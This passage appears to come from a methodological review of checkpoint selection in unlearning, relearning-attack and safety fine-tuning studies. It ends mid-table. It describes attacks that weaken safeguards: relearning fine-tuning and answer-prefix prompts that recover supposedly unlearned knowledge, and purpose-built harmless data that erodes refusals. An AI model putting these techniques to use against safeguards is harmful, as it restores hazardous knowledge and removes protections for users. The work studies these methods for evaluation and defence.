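With 32 validation examples, the accuracy rule's choice averaged 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, and additional examples only brought it level. The loss rule is a weak baseline because it does worse than no selection. A paper that left out the comparison with the last checkpoint could still truthfully report that its accuracy rule improves with more data and beats a standard alternative by 0.7 points. Its readers would probably conclude that selection was worth the trouble.

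The study could not establish whether the accuracy rule does better or worse than using the last checkpoint, so it does not show that selection is useless. The rule's interval allows for a gain or a loss of about a third of a point. Results also varied a lot across the 19 combinations of model and training setup, with the rule beating the last checkpoint in 9 and doing worse in 10.

Most of these analyses reused predictions from existing runs, so the researchers chose the analyses after the data existed. For a stricter test, they fixed the protocol before training 12 new runs on commonsense questions, and fixed every checkpoint choice before scoring it on 4,000 test questions. The results followed the same pattern as the mathematics runs. With 1,024 validation questions, the accuracy rule beat the loss rule by 1.05 points. Its gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, with an interval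 from −0.06 to +0.22.

Reusing test questions also inflated the agreement rule's gain less than the gain from choosing by accuracy. When the researchers chose and scored checkpoints on the same half of the questions, the agreement rule's gain was 0.31 points higher than on the other half, compared with 1.29 points for choosing by accuracy. The agreement rule doesn't use the correct answers, so it is less likely to favour a checkpoint that scored well by luck. By the same logic, a developer who chooses a checkpoint on one measure and reports another should introduce less bias than one who maximises the reported score.

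These results make the last checkpoint a reasonable default for this kind of fine-tuning, but they don't carry over to unlearning. The fine-tuning runs gradually reduced the size of the training steps, so the model changed less towards the end, and every step was meant to improve it at the task. Unlearning by gradient ascent keeps pushing the model away from the text it is meant to forget long after it has stopped producing that text, so the last checkpoint can be the worst.

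### A robot policy scored on old and new scenes

A robotics experiment shows how checkpoint selection can affect the results of a small test. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) compressed a robot-control model from 12 layers to 8. The smaller model failed all 72 attempts to put an aubergine in a basket in a simulator. Jia repaired it with 10,000 more training steps, in which half of the examples were recordings of the original model succeeding.

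Jia ran 36 attempts on 12 starting layouts to choose a checkpoint. The checkpoint at step 8,000 scored highest, and Jia committed to it before running 36 attempts on 12 different layouts. Jia also tested the neighbouring checkpoints on those layouts.

| Model | Successes on selection layouts | Successes on held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 layers | 19 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Repaired, step 6,000 | 20 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
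| Repaired, step 8,000 (chosen) | 24 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Repaired, step 10,000 | 20 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

On the layouts used to select it, the chosen checkpoint beats the original model by 14 percentage points. On the held-out layouts, it succeeds on one more attempt than the original, which Jia reports as parity. Jia declined to report the 21 successes at step 10,000 because choosing that checkpoint would have relied on the held-out scores.

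There are two plausible reasons for the drop from 24 to 18. The model may have specialised in the selection layouts, since the recordings used for the repair came from them, or step 8,000 may have been chosen because of a lucky score. The other two repaired checkpoints trained on the same recordings and did not drop, which suggests luck. When Jia ran the step 8,000 checkpoint on the selection layouts again for another experiment, it succeeded 22 times. With a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of a score out of 36 is three attempts, so a difference of six between two such scores is not unusual. The experiment is too small to show how much each explanation contributed, but the held-out score is the better estimate either way.

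### How unlearning studies choose their checkpoint

The last checkpoint of an unlearning run may have collapsed, so researchers need a rule for choosing which one to keep. Recent papers differ in how much data they use to choose and in how well they separate that choice from the reported result.

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to make models stop endorsing two political narratives, including the claim that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, for up to 260 steps, and tested each on 15 answers. To help choose a checkpoint, they used the score s(1 − g)², where s is the relative fall in endorsements among usable answers and g is the share of answers that are broken. If endorsements fall from 40 to 10 in 50 answers and 5 answers are broken, the score is 0.75 × 0.9², or about 0.61. They also looked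 through the candidate checkpoints' answers before making the final choice, and then reported results on 150 answers.

The 150 answers include the 15 used to choose the checkpoint, so some selection bias remains. It is small because those 15 are a tenth of the total. If luck made their endorsement rate 20 percentage points too low, the reported rate would be only 2 points too low. Choosing a checkpoint based on 15 answers is the more serious weakness, since a single answer moves the rate by almost 7 points and there can be 26 checkpoints to choose from.

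In the larger test, the chosen checkpoint endorsed the narrative more often than the original model did in at least seven of the study's 104 combinations of model, narrative, language and method. For one model in Traditional Chinese, all four unlearning methods raised endorsements, from 64 of 150 answers to between 88 and 103. In another combination, 72% of the chosen checkpoint's answers were broken. Either these runs produced no good checkpoint, or 15 answers were too few to identify one. The selection score doesn't distinguish a harmful checkpoint from one that changed nothing, because it counts any increase in endorsements as zero. The labels add further noise. An automatic classifier assigned them, and about a quarter of the answers it marked as endorsements did not meet the strict definition when a person checked them. These failures are visible because Makovska and Fletcher published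 the results for every combination.

In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) modified gradient ascent to stop raising the model's loss on a text to be forgotten once it reaches a target range, which comes from similar texts that were not in the training data. For a benchmark of news articles, Yao ran 50 steps and used 200 examples to choose the checkpoint at which the share of texts still below the range was closest to half. Yao fixed this rule before the full evaluation, so the reported scores could not influence it. But the rule relies on the method's own target, so it may favor that method over its rivals. It also can't guarantee a good checkpoint, since with one of three seeds, 93% of the texts were still below the range at the chosen step. Yao ran the benchmark's official tests with only one seed, which was different from that one.

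Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, set out to show that models retain knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They applied unlearning to knowledge about Elon Musk, then asked questions that described him without naming him. Their headline measure is the share of answers in which the model's reasoning names him. They tried five step sizes and up to three passes through the data, and chose a checkpoint for each method without using the headline measure. They first excluded checkpoints that still named Musk when asked directly, then broken ones, which had repetitive output or a perplexity above 100 on ordinary text. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and rises with the loss.) From the rest, they chose the checkpoint with the highest perplexity on the forget set.

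Their published results don't quite follow the numerical part of this rule. For one method on Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other behaviour, they chose the second pass, which had a forget-set perplexity of 70. The third pass had a forget-set perplexity of 4,472, and its perplexity on ordinary text was about 14, far below the limit. They describe the third-pass model as collapsed, so they probably ruled it out by judging its output. At the second pass, the reasoning named Musk in 90% of cases, while their plot shows the leak disappearing at the third. Their conclusion that this method leaves the knowledge in place therefore depends on where they drew the line for a broken model, and they give no number for it. Researchers who want to show that unlearning fails can be biased too, towards checkpoints with too little unlearning.

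They also report that direct recall collapses after the first pass while the leak in the reasoning stays near 100%. The first pass seems to have changed how the model answers in general, so part of that collapse may not be forgetting. In the chosen NPO run on Qwen3-8B, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.31 to 0.10 on questions about Musk, and from 0.27 to 0.07 on material the model was supposed to keep.

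| Study | Data used for the choice | Separation from the reported test | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makovska and Fletcher | 15 answers per checkpoint | Choice fixed first, but the 15 answers are among the 150 reported | Very small selection sample |
| Yao | 200 examples | Rule fixed before the full evaluation | Rule based on the method's own target; official tests with one seed |
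| Maharjan and Liu | Direct questions, forget set and ordinary text | Choice made without the headline measure | "Broken" partly a matter of judgement |
| Jia (robotics) | 36 attempts | Choice locked, then tested on new layouts | Small test; repair data came from the selection layouts |

All of these rules pick one checkpoint for the whole forget set. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no single checkpoint can suit every forgotten example, because some need more unlearning than others. In image classifiers, they build a continuous curve of models between the original and an unlearned version, so users can choose how to balance forgetting and usefulness.

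They support this by calculating that, for 100 forgotten examples and 10 training epochs (passes through the data), a 95% chance of unlearning every example at its own best epoch would take about 3 × 10⁹⁹ separate models. The formula assumes that each example's best epoch is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere in the run. Similar examples probably have similar best epochs, so the true number should be far lower. The point still matters for reporting, because an average forgetting score can combine examples that the model still remembers with others that it has forgotten too thoroughly. A curve of models also gives its developer an unlimited number of candidates, which makes a fresh test of the chosen one more important.

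### The case for stopping early

Developers release one checkpoint of a model, and they have good reason to choose one that performs well. If the last checkpoint has collapsed, its score measures a model that nobody would use. Reporting the last checkpoint isn't neutral either, because the developer also chooses the number of training steps.

There is good evidence that stopping early can help. Makovska and Fletcher found that early checkpoints often left the narrative largely intact, while late ones often suppressed it only by producing repetitive or empty text. The median chosen step for each method was between 150 and 180, well before the limit of 260.

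In adversarial training, an image classifier learns from images with small alterations designed to fool it. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that resistance to such alterations on new images peaked partway through training and then declined, even as it kept improving on the training images, a pattern known as robust overfitting. The paper also found that stopping plain adversarial training early matched the gains of almost all later, more elaborate methods. A new method scored at its best checkpoint could therefore seem to beat plain adversarial training scored at its last, even if the whole difference came from the stopping point.

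Stopping unlearning early preserves more of a model's usefulness, but it also weakens forgetting. On Yao's 200 selection examples, continuing from step 40 to step 50 raised the loss on forgotten texts by 0.27 and the loss on retained texts by 0.25. The earlier checkpoint is more useful mainly because it has forgotten less. In the full evaluation, even the step-40 checkpoint had raised the loss on retained texts almost as much as on forgotten texts (0.91 compared with 0.98), so choosing between these two checkpoints cannot prevent the damage to retained texts.

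A stopping step that works well in one run also may not work well in another. Yao's rule gave step 40 with one seed and step 50 with the other two. In Makovska and Fletcher's experiments, the chosen step for NPO ranged from 10 to 240, depending on the model, language and narrative. A team that copies step 40 may therefore stop much too early or too late. To reproduce the result, the team needs the selection rule, and repeated runs test the method fairly only if the team applies the rule in each one.

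## Experiments on relearning after unlearning

A checkpoint that no longer answers questions about the forget set may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but fail to express it. Researchers use relearning experiments to try to find out which. They also choose the number of fine-tuning steps, and in one case changing that number overturned a conclusion about what makes knowledge return.

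### How a relearning experiment works

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, worked out a design that several later studies build on. One of their experiments used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and had four steps:

1. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten authors, and kept checkpoints from different points in the run.
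2. They picked one book by each author and set aside pairs that mention its title as test items.
3. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on other pairs from the forget set, none of which contain that title.
4. They put the test questions to the fine-tuned model and counted how often the title appeared in its answers.

When the unlearning had been short, more than 70% of the missing titles came back. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover.

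If the fine-tuning data contains the answers, a model can learn them during the attack. Hu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it, among other things, who Harry's friends are. The books contain the answer, so a correct reply is weak evidence of what the model remembered.

Fine-tuning data that leaves out the exact answer could still reveal it indirectly. The best check is to run the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the material. Yoon and colleagues did this in their TOFU experiments, where the test questions ask for the full names of ten forgotten authors. The same-topic fine-tuning set asks other things about those ten, such as where they were born, while the same-format set asks for the full names of authors the model was supposed to keep. A model trained without the ten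 authors scored 0% on the test questions after 11, 23, 35 and 47 steps of fine-tuning on either set.

The same-topic questions contain the forgotten authors' names, and some also give the birthplace, so the data holds parts of the answers in reverse order. Without the never-trained model as a control, new learning could explain any recovery from this set.

Other controls deal with other explanations:

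| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No test answers in the fine-tuning data | The model learned the answers during the attack |
| Same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the material | The data gave the answers away indirectly, or they were easy to guess |
| Test before any fine-tuning | Unlearning had never suppressed the answers |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | The content of the data mattered, when any further training would have done the same |
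| Test of general ability | Little came back because the model was broken |
| Same number of steps for every dataset | One dataset recovered more only because the model trained on it for longer |

Yoon and colleagues also checked whether same-format data merely gives the model practice at the test format. They unlearned a set of biology texts and tested the model on five questions about a few paragraphs on ACE, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. One fine-tuning set copied those paragraphs but replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that enzymes became "caravans". Another copied the format of the test questions. The nonsense paragraphs restored far more of the model's score, bringing it close to the original after about 24 steps. This counts against the practice explanation, though five questions is a very small test. The nonsense paragraphs also kept the enzyme's name, so they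 shared some of the original topic.

### How the reporting step changed a conclusion about causes

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, sorts fine-tuning data by how relevant it is to the forgotten topic. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant set describes the character, the middle set is general text about wizards and magic, and the least relevant is Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The BLUR team found that recovery followed this order and concluded that topical relevance was the main cause. Yoon and colleagues re-examined the experiment and found two problems with when recovery was measured.

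BLUR measured recovery after one epoch, but its datasets differed in size. With a batch size of 16, for example, one pass through 160 texts updates the model ten times, while one pass through 32 texts updates it twice. A larger dataset could therefore produce more recovery only because the model trained for more steps.

This can't explain every difference, because on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, the most relevant set and the middle set received the same number of steps. Recovery rose and fell during the run, and the middle set overtook the most relevant one after two steps, so which set ranked higher depended on when the researchers stopped.

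Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with BLUR's data and questions but gave every dataset within a benchmark the same number of steps: 9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. They tested the model at every step and reported peak recovery. The advantage of relevant data largely disappeared. The middle set often did nearly as well as the most relevant one, and on Harry Potter even Lorem ipsum did about as well as the other two.

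The upward bias of peak recovery is a minor concern here, because each dataset in a benchmark had the same number of chances and the tests had between 200 and 1,702 questions. The step budgets are a bigger limitation, since we can't tell from four steps on RWKU how the datasets would rank after forty.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because it can rate a false answer above a true one. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of the original model using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference is "The capital of France is Paris". "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5, while "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. Lorem ipsum may therefore have restored the original model's way of writing more than its knowledge of Harry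 Potter. There was also no never-trained model for these benchmarks that could have resolved this doubt.

The re-analysis removes the evidence that topic is the main cause, but it doesn't establish another one. Yoon and colleagues propose syntactic similarity, or how closely the structure of the fine-tuning text matches that of the forgotten text. They score this from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character edits it takes to turn one text into the other. In BLUR, all nine datasets score between 0.18 and 0.23, which is too narrow a range to show much about the effect of similarity. The TOFU sets differ more, with 0.45 for same-format questions and 0.23 for same-topic ones, and the TOFU evaluation checks for exact names.

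### Unlearning steps against relearning steps

Yoon and colleagues tested combinations of unlearning and relearning step counts on TOFU and found that recovery depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on same-topic data recovered no names at any step count within the budget. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on same-format data recovered names after only a few updates. A team that tried only same-topic data could have called the checkpoint secure even after carefully varying the number of steps.

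The experiments compared three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from the original model's outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere. SCRUB suppressed the names much earlier than the other two, but it was also much more vulnerable to relearning, and training on same-format data restored the names completely. Under the usual test, which includes no relearning, SCRUB would have looked like the most efficient of the three.

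They found a similar pattern in models trained to answer that they don't know, or to prefer such answers. These models stopped giving the names earlier than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, then recovered almost fully within a few steps. In these experiments, early suppression did not indicate that the suppression would last. A plausible reason is that a method can suppress an answer quickly by making a small change that is easy to reverse.

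They report that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, recovers forgotten names faster than fine-tuning the whole model. This comparison is harder to interpret because the step size was fifty times larger for LoRA (0.0001 versus 0.000002). LoRA normally needs larger steps, so the step sizes aren't directly comparable, but neither are the step counts. The result shows that an attacker with little computing power can succeed, but not that LoRA itself causes faster recovery.

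### Recovery curves with different shapes

In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, the share of recovered titles peaked partway through the relearning attack, then fell beyond 40 steps for every unlearning checkpoint. The model may have started to memorise the fine-tuning pairs, which name other books, and to answer with those titles instead.

Yoon and colleagues used three measures to score one run with same-format data: whether the answer gave the exact name, how similar its meaning was to that of the original model's answer, and whether GPT-4o judged that the model had recovered the name.

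| Relearning steps | Exact name | Similarity in meaning | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 23 | 80% | 0.71 | 90% |
| 35 | 70% | 0.71 | 100% |
| 47 | 70% | 0.73 | 90% |

The three measures peak at different steps, but this is a minor concern. The percentages move in increments of ten points, which suggests ten test questions, so a drop from 80% to 70% would be one answer. More importantly, all three measures jump between steps 11 and 23. An evaluation that ended at step 11 would have shown modest recovery.

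Singh and colleagues found much slower relearning when they tested their own method, JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions from the forget set. The set has 100 questions on five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on the questions about two of the events and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model answered 76% of the full set correctly, which would be about 46 of 60 if these three events are typical.

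The study uses a strict test of forgetting, counting a question as remembered if the model answers it correctly in any of 15 wordings, with or without some other questions placed in front. With so many tries, a model that never knew the facts might also get a few right. The study doesn't include such a model for comparison, so the 9 answers may overstate how much knowledge this attack recovered. The curve was still rising at 600 steps, and the single extra answer after that is too little to show whether it had levelled off.

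JensUn's resistance also depends on the unlearning checkpoint. In another test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 600 steps on the retain set, which covers related events. The table gives the share of forgotten questions the models could answer before and after this fine-tuning.

| Method | 200 unlearning steps: before | After relearning | 400 unlearning steps: before | After relearning |
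|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 53% | 1% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 51% | 2% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 24% | 11% | 23% |
| JensUn | 0% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Singh and colleagues' main comparison of methods uses 200 unlearning steps, and at that setting JensUn ends up level with RMU after relearning. At 400 steps JensUn is far ahead, and the description of it as the only method robust to relearning is based on that checkpoint. The model remained useful after the longer run, since a judge rated its general answers about as good as the original model's. The paper reports both results, so readers can see that doubling the unlearning steps helped JensUn a lot and the other methods hardly at all.

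Recovery can also start late. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 rounds of gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to remove research abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained the model on different kinds and amounts of data, with amounts expressed as a percentage of the forget set's size.

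| Amount of relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

At 100%, unrelated text also restores most of the accuracy, so researchers who stopped at 10% would wrongly conclude that only the forgotten data is dangerous.

It is less clear what the model recovered. Xu and colleagues class it as a model whose performance also collapsed on the retain set, so it had lost far more than the removed texts. Fine-tuning on any coherent text could plausibly repair its general language ability, and that alone would raise its accuracy on abstracts and code. The study doesn't include a model that had never seen the forget set, which would show how much of the 65.7% is possible without any memory of it.

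### The case for one small budget

Testing many step counts, datasets and step sizes takes a lot of work, so some researchers prefer a single attack that takes little compute. Ataee and Triantafillou argue for this in the paper on TRIAGE, their framework for measuring what unlearning changes inside a model. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, a little over 60 steps, and measured how much accuracy returned on the WMDP questions.

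They argue that a relearning attack should use little computing power, so that the result reflects how easily the knowledge returns rather than how much computing power the attacker used. Every model gets the same budget, so the results are comparable. They accept that a stronger attack would recover more, and they claim only to rank the models at this budget, not to establish any absolute level of security.

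Fixing the budget in advance prevents researchers from choosing the step afterwards. A small budget also limits how much the model can learn from the attack, which matters here because the fine-tuning data comes from the forget set.

The ordering may not hold at other budgets, though, because recovery curves can cross. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one budget, so their results can't show whether any of these curves cross. They expected a stronger attack to recover more from every checkpoint, but that doesn't always hold if "stronger" means longer, given what happened after 40 steps in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

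Even at the chosen budget, the ordering needs care. These are the gains in accuracy after the attack on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change, general text mostly unaffected | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Widespread damage | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

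The methods that rank best by how little the model regained are those that had removed almost nothing and those that had severely damaged the model. Ataee and Triantafillou point this out and use their internal measurements to separate the groups. An ordinary test of forgetting and general ability before the attack would largely separate them too.

The methods in the middle group also differed in how much they had lowered accuracy before relearning. RMU had cut accuracy on the forgotten questions by 48% of its original value, and DPO by only 9%. RMU regained 27 points. A smaller gain for DPO would mostly reflect that it had less accuracy to regain.

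A small budget is still useful for finding methods that fail quickly. RMU and Adaptive-RMU lost so much of their effect in about 60 steps that they can be called fragile without a longer test. The ranking of the methods that don't fail quickly is uncertain. Testing the same run at several steps would require more evaluations but no extra training to reach the last step tested.

### Forecasting recovery without an attack

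Predicting recovery from the unlearned model alone would take even less compute. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning had changed the model's sensitivity to its own weights on text from the forget set. Across 11 attacked models, those with larger changes tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). Without the three wrecked models, the ordinary correlation is 0.76, but three of the remaining eight had barely changed and had nothing to recover. Part of the correlation therefore only reflects whether the unlearning method had any real effect.

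Xu and colleagues measured how far the model's internal activity had moved from its original position, averaged over the layers, and found the opposite pattern. In Yi-6B, models recovered well after a small shift and badly after a large one. The two findings are compatible, because a model has to change somewhat before there is anything to recover, and a very large change may be irreversible.

But distances aren't comparable across models. Yi-6B recovered fully from a distance of 31.7. Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved only 1.3 under aggressive unlearning with NPO but recovered to just 44%, whereas it recovered to 77% or more after milder runs of the same method. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed budget and a fixed source of data. The forecast also seems to need calibration for each model, which means running some relearning attacks.

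### What fast recovery shows and slow recovery leaves open

Fast recovery is strong evidence of hidden knowledge when a model that never learned the material still recalls none of it after the same retraining. In the TOFU experiment, the same-format questions never mention the forgotten authors, and a model without the knowledge learned no names from them. When an unlearned model produces those names after about two dozen steps, they must have come from its weights.

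Yoon and colleagues confirmed this without any fine-tuning. They gave the unlearned model the opening words of the correct answer, up to the name. The model supplied the right name about 90% of the time, even at checkpoints where it had mostly stopped answering the plain question. Unlearning had suppressed the standard opening, "The full name of the author is", more than the names themselves. Training on other authors' names restores that opening, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name.

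The remedy this suggested was to rewrite the forget set in many different wordings before unlearning, so that the model would have no standard phrase to suppress. After 50 unlearning steps on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on same-format data no longer recovered any names. That test was easier than it appears, because the fine-tuning questions kept their old format and their similarity to the rewritten forget set was only 0.22, about the same as for the same-topic data that had failed before. An attacker could vary the wording too. The opening-words test provides better evidence, since its success rate also fell, to 30% at 25 unlearning steps and to zero after that.

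A model can also recover slowly because unlearning damaged it. Xu and colleagues ran the 100 rounds of gradient ascent on Yi-6B with two step sizes. With the smaller one, accuracy on the forget set fell to 9% and returned to 80% after relearning on the whole forget set. With a step size six times larger, it fell to zero and returned to only 2%. Accuracy on the retain set in the second run was also about 2%, down from 65.5%, so judging that run by its recovery score alone would mistake general damage for permanent forgetting.

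Xu and colleagues found a more promising case, using a method that changes only the weights it identifies as most influential. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose to only 31.5% after relearning on unrelated text, while the model kept most of its accuracy on the retain set. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to say "seemingly", because they retrained the model only on retained or unrelated data in that experiment. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the knowledge.

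JensUn is the stronger candidate for durable forgetting, because Singh and colleagues used part of the forget set, trained for 1,000 steps and started from a model that still worked well. But a weak attack would produce the same slow curve. In their main relearning tests, they searched for an effective number of steps but reported only one step size, which alone can change the number of steps an attack needs by a large factor. The fine-tuning data also covered different events than the test questions, so it may have done little to restore any remaining knowledge. Until another team tries larger step sizes and other kinds of data, the result of 9 answers out of 60 shows only how far this attack got.

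## Experiments on refusal training followed by ordinary fine-tuning

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so later fine-tuning can make the model dangerous just by changing how it tends to respond. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for its own customers on harmless data may accidentally end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. The size of this effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on when researchers test the model and what they count as harm.

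### How harmless data weakens refusals

The usual starting point is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), both models gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning. The rate of harmful answers was slightly lower after five epochs than after one, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that it generally rose with more epochs.

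Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning alone causes the damage. They kept the questions from both collections but replaced the answers with the model's own. Harmful answers increased much less, which suggests that new content or format in the answers matters more than the fine-tuning process. With Dolly's questions, this training made the model slightly safer after one epoch, but further training left it slightly less safe than the original. Whether the training appears to improve or reduce safety therefore depends on how many epochs the model has completed when it is tested.

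Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose a more specific cause. Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer these harmless requests can also make it less likely to refuse in general, so it starts to comply with harmful requests that never appeared in the training data.

### Results at 300 and 1,000 steps

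To test this idea, Wang and colleagues built a set of harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary answer. An automatic content check flagged none of the examples as harmful. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, made their main comparison at step 300, and continued some runs to step 1,000. A language-model judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

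| Fine-tuning data | Harm score, step 300 | Harm score, step 1,000 | Attack success rate, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Purpose-built harmless data | 2.56 | 2.47 | 94% |
| Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones | 1.20 | – | – |
| Role-play examples | 1.26 | – | – |
| Plain paraphrases | – | 1.27 | 16% |
| Over-cautious wording | – | 1.55 | 23% |
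| Answers from a less strict model | – | 1.24 | 5% |

Only two of these datasets have results at both steps, and they stay in the same order. The other five have results at just one step, so we can't tell whether the full ranking holds.

In a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was also 94% at step 300, up from 1% before fine-tuning. Because the models differ, the matching figures don't show that the rate stayed level. The harm scores of 2.56 and 2.47 are better evidence that the damage lasted, because both come from the same model.

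Other runs were less stable. With some versions of the data, the 3B model complied with many harmful requests early in training, then largely recovered by step 300. Mixing the purpose-built data with ordinary instructions also produced temporary peaks in the attack success rate. By step 1,000, the rate was 15% when half of the examples were purpose-built and 72% when nine tenths were. The 94% figure does not estimate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because few users would have data made up almost entirely of requests the model is inclined to refuse.

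The attack success rate also overstates the harm, because Wang and colleagues count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. At step 300, the 8B model with the 94% rate had an average harm score of 2.82, compared with 4.64 for the same model fine-tuned on openly harmful data. Many of its answers must have given little or no harmful help.

### Change over epochs and variation between tests

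Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions barely affected the 3B model, but Fraser and colleagues saw harmful answers increase substantially with similar data. Their runs were about as long, at roughly 1,140 steps, but used batches of 64 examples instead of 4. Their models therefore processed about 73,000 examples, counting repeats, while the 3B model had processed 4,000 by step 1,000. This may explain part of the difference, though the studies also used different models, step sizes and tests. Fraser and colleagues also describe their starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions released without instruction tuning, so it is unclear how much refusal training these models had received.

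Their experiment separates three sources of variation that a single score combines. A model chooses its words partly at random, so they tested one fine-tuned model five times at each epoch to measure variation between tests. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds to measure variation between training runs, and they compared the results across five epochs. Each test measured the attack success rate on 440 harmful requests.

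Repeated tests of the same model generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Seeds differed most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, with rates from 73% to 82%. With 440 requests, randomness in the answers alone would spread five results over at most about 5 percentage points on average. Differences in training therefore probably contributed to the 9-point range, although this is the most extreme case in the study.

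The change over epochs was clearer. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more harmful requests than the originals, and after the first epoch the rate rose further or stayed about level. The evidence that fine-tuning made these models less safe therefore doesn't depend on a single test. Small differences are much less certain. A developer who compares two refusal methods with one training run each could mistake a difference between seeds for an improvement.

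Fraser and colleagues found the opposite trend when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface in June 2025. The model gave fewer harmful answers than before, probably because OpenAI applied extra safeguards during or after the fine-tuning. The interface saved only the last three checkpoints, so they could test the model and report results after epochs 3, 4 and 5 but not after the first two.

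### When the metric reverses the trend

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five datasets for five epochs, with four LoRA settings each, which gave 400 checkpoints. Two automatic judges scored the answers to harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 flags answers with harmful content, and the harmfulness rate is the share it flags. The other judge checks whether the answer does what the user asked, which gives the compliance rate.

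Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness often fell from epoch 1 to epoch 5 while compliance rose overall. The extra epochs would therefore seem to make the model safer if researchers measured only harmfulness, but less safe if they measured only compliance. Researchers who stopped at epoch 1 would see neither trend.

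Both measurements can be correct, because a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use at a family dinner, and the fine-tuned Llama model replied with a bland remark about the economy. The compliance judge counted this as fulfilling the request, but a separate tool gave it a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1. Vishnubhotla and colleagues speculate that small models also write less coherent answers, which are harder for the judges to classify.

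This difference may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about later epochs. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance with the same judge and found that it rose or stayed level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness fell, but their compliance results for the 1B model agree with the earlier study's.

The measured change in harmfulness also depends on which checkpoint is used as the baseline. Llama-3.2-1B often became less harmful after epoch 1, but on average it was still more harmful than before fine-tuning. The choice of benchmark can also change the result. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was well below its original harmfulness rate on one set of requests and above it on another.

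Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by the ability the user wanted the model to gain. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will probably keep the version that is best at mathematics, so that version's safety is what matters. In their runs, this was generally the checkpoint from the last epoch. The next table gives results for the most accurate checkpoint after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

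| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
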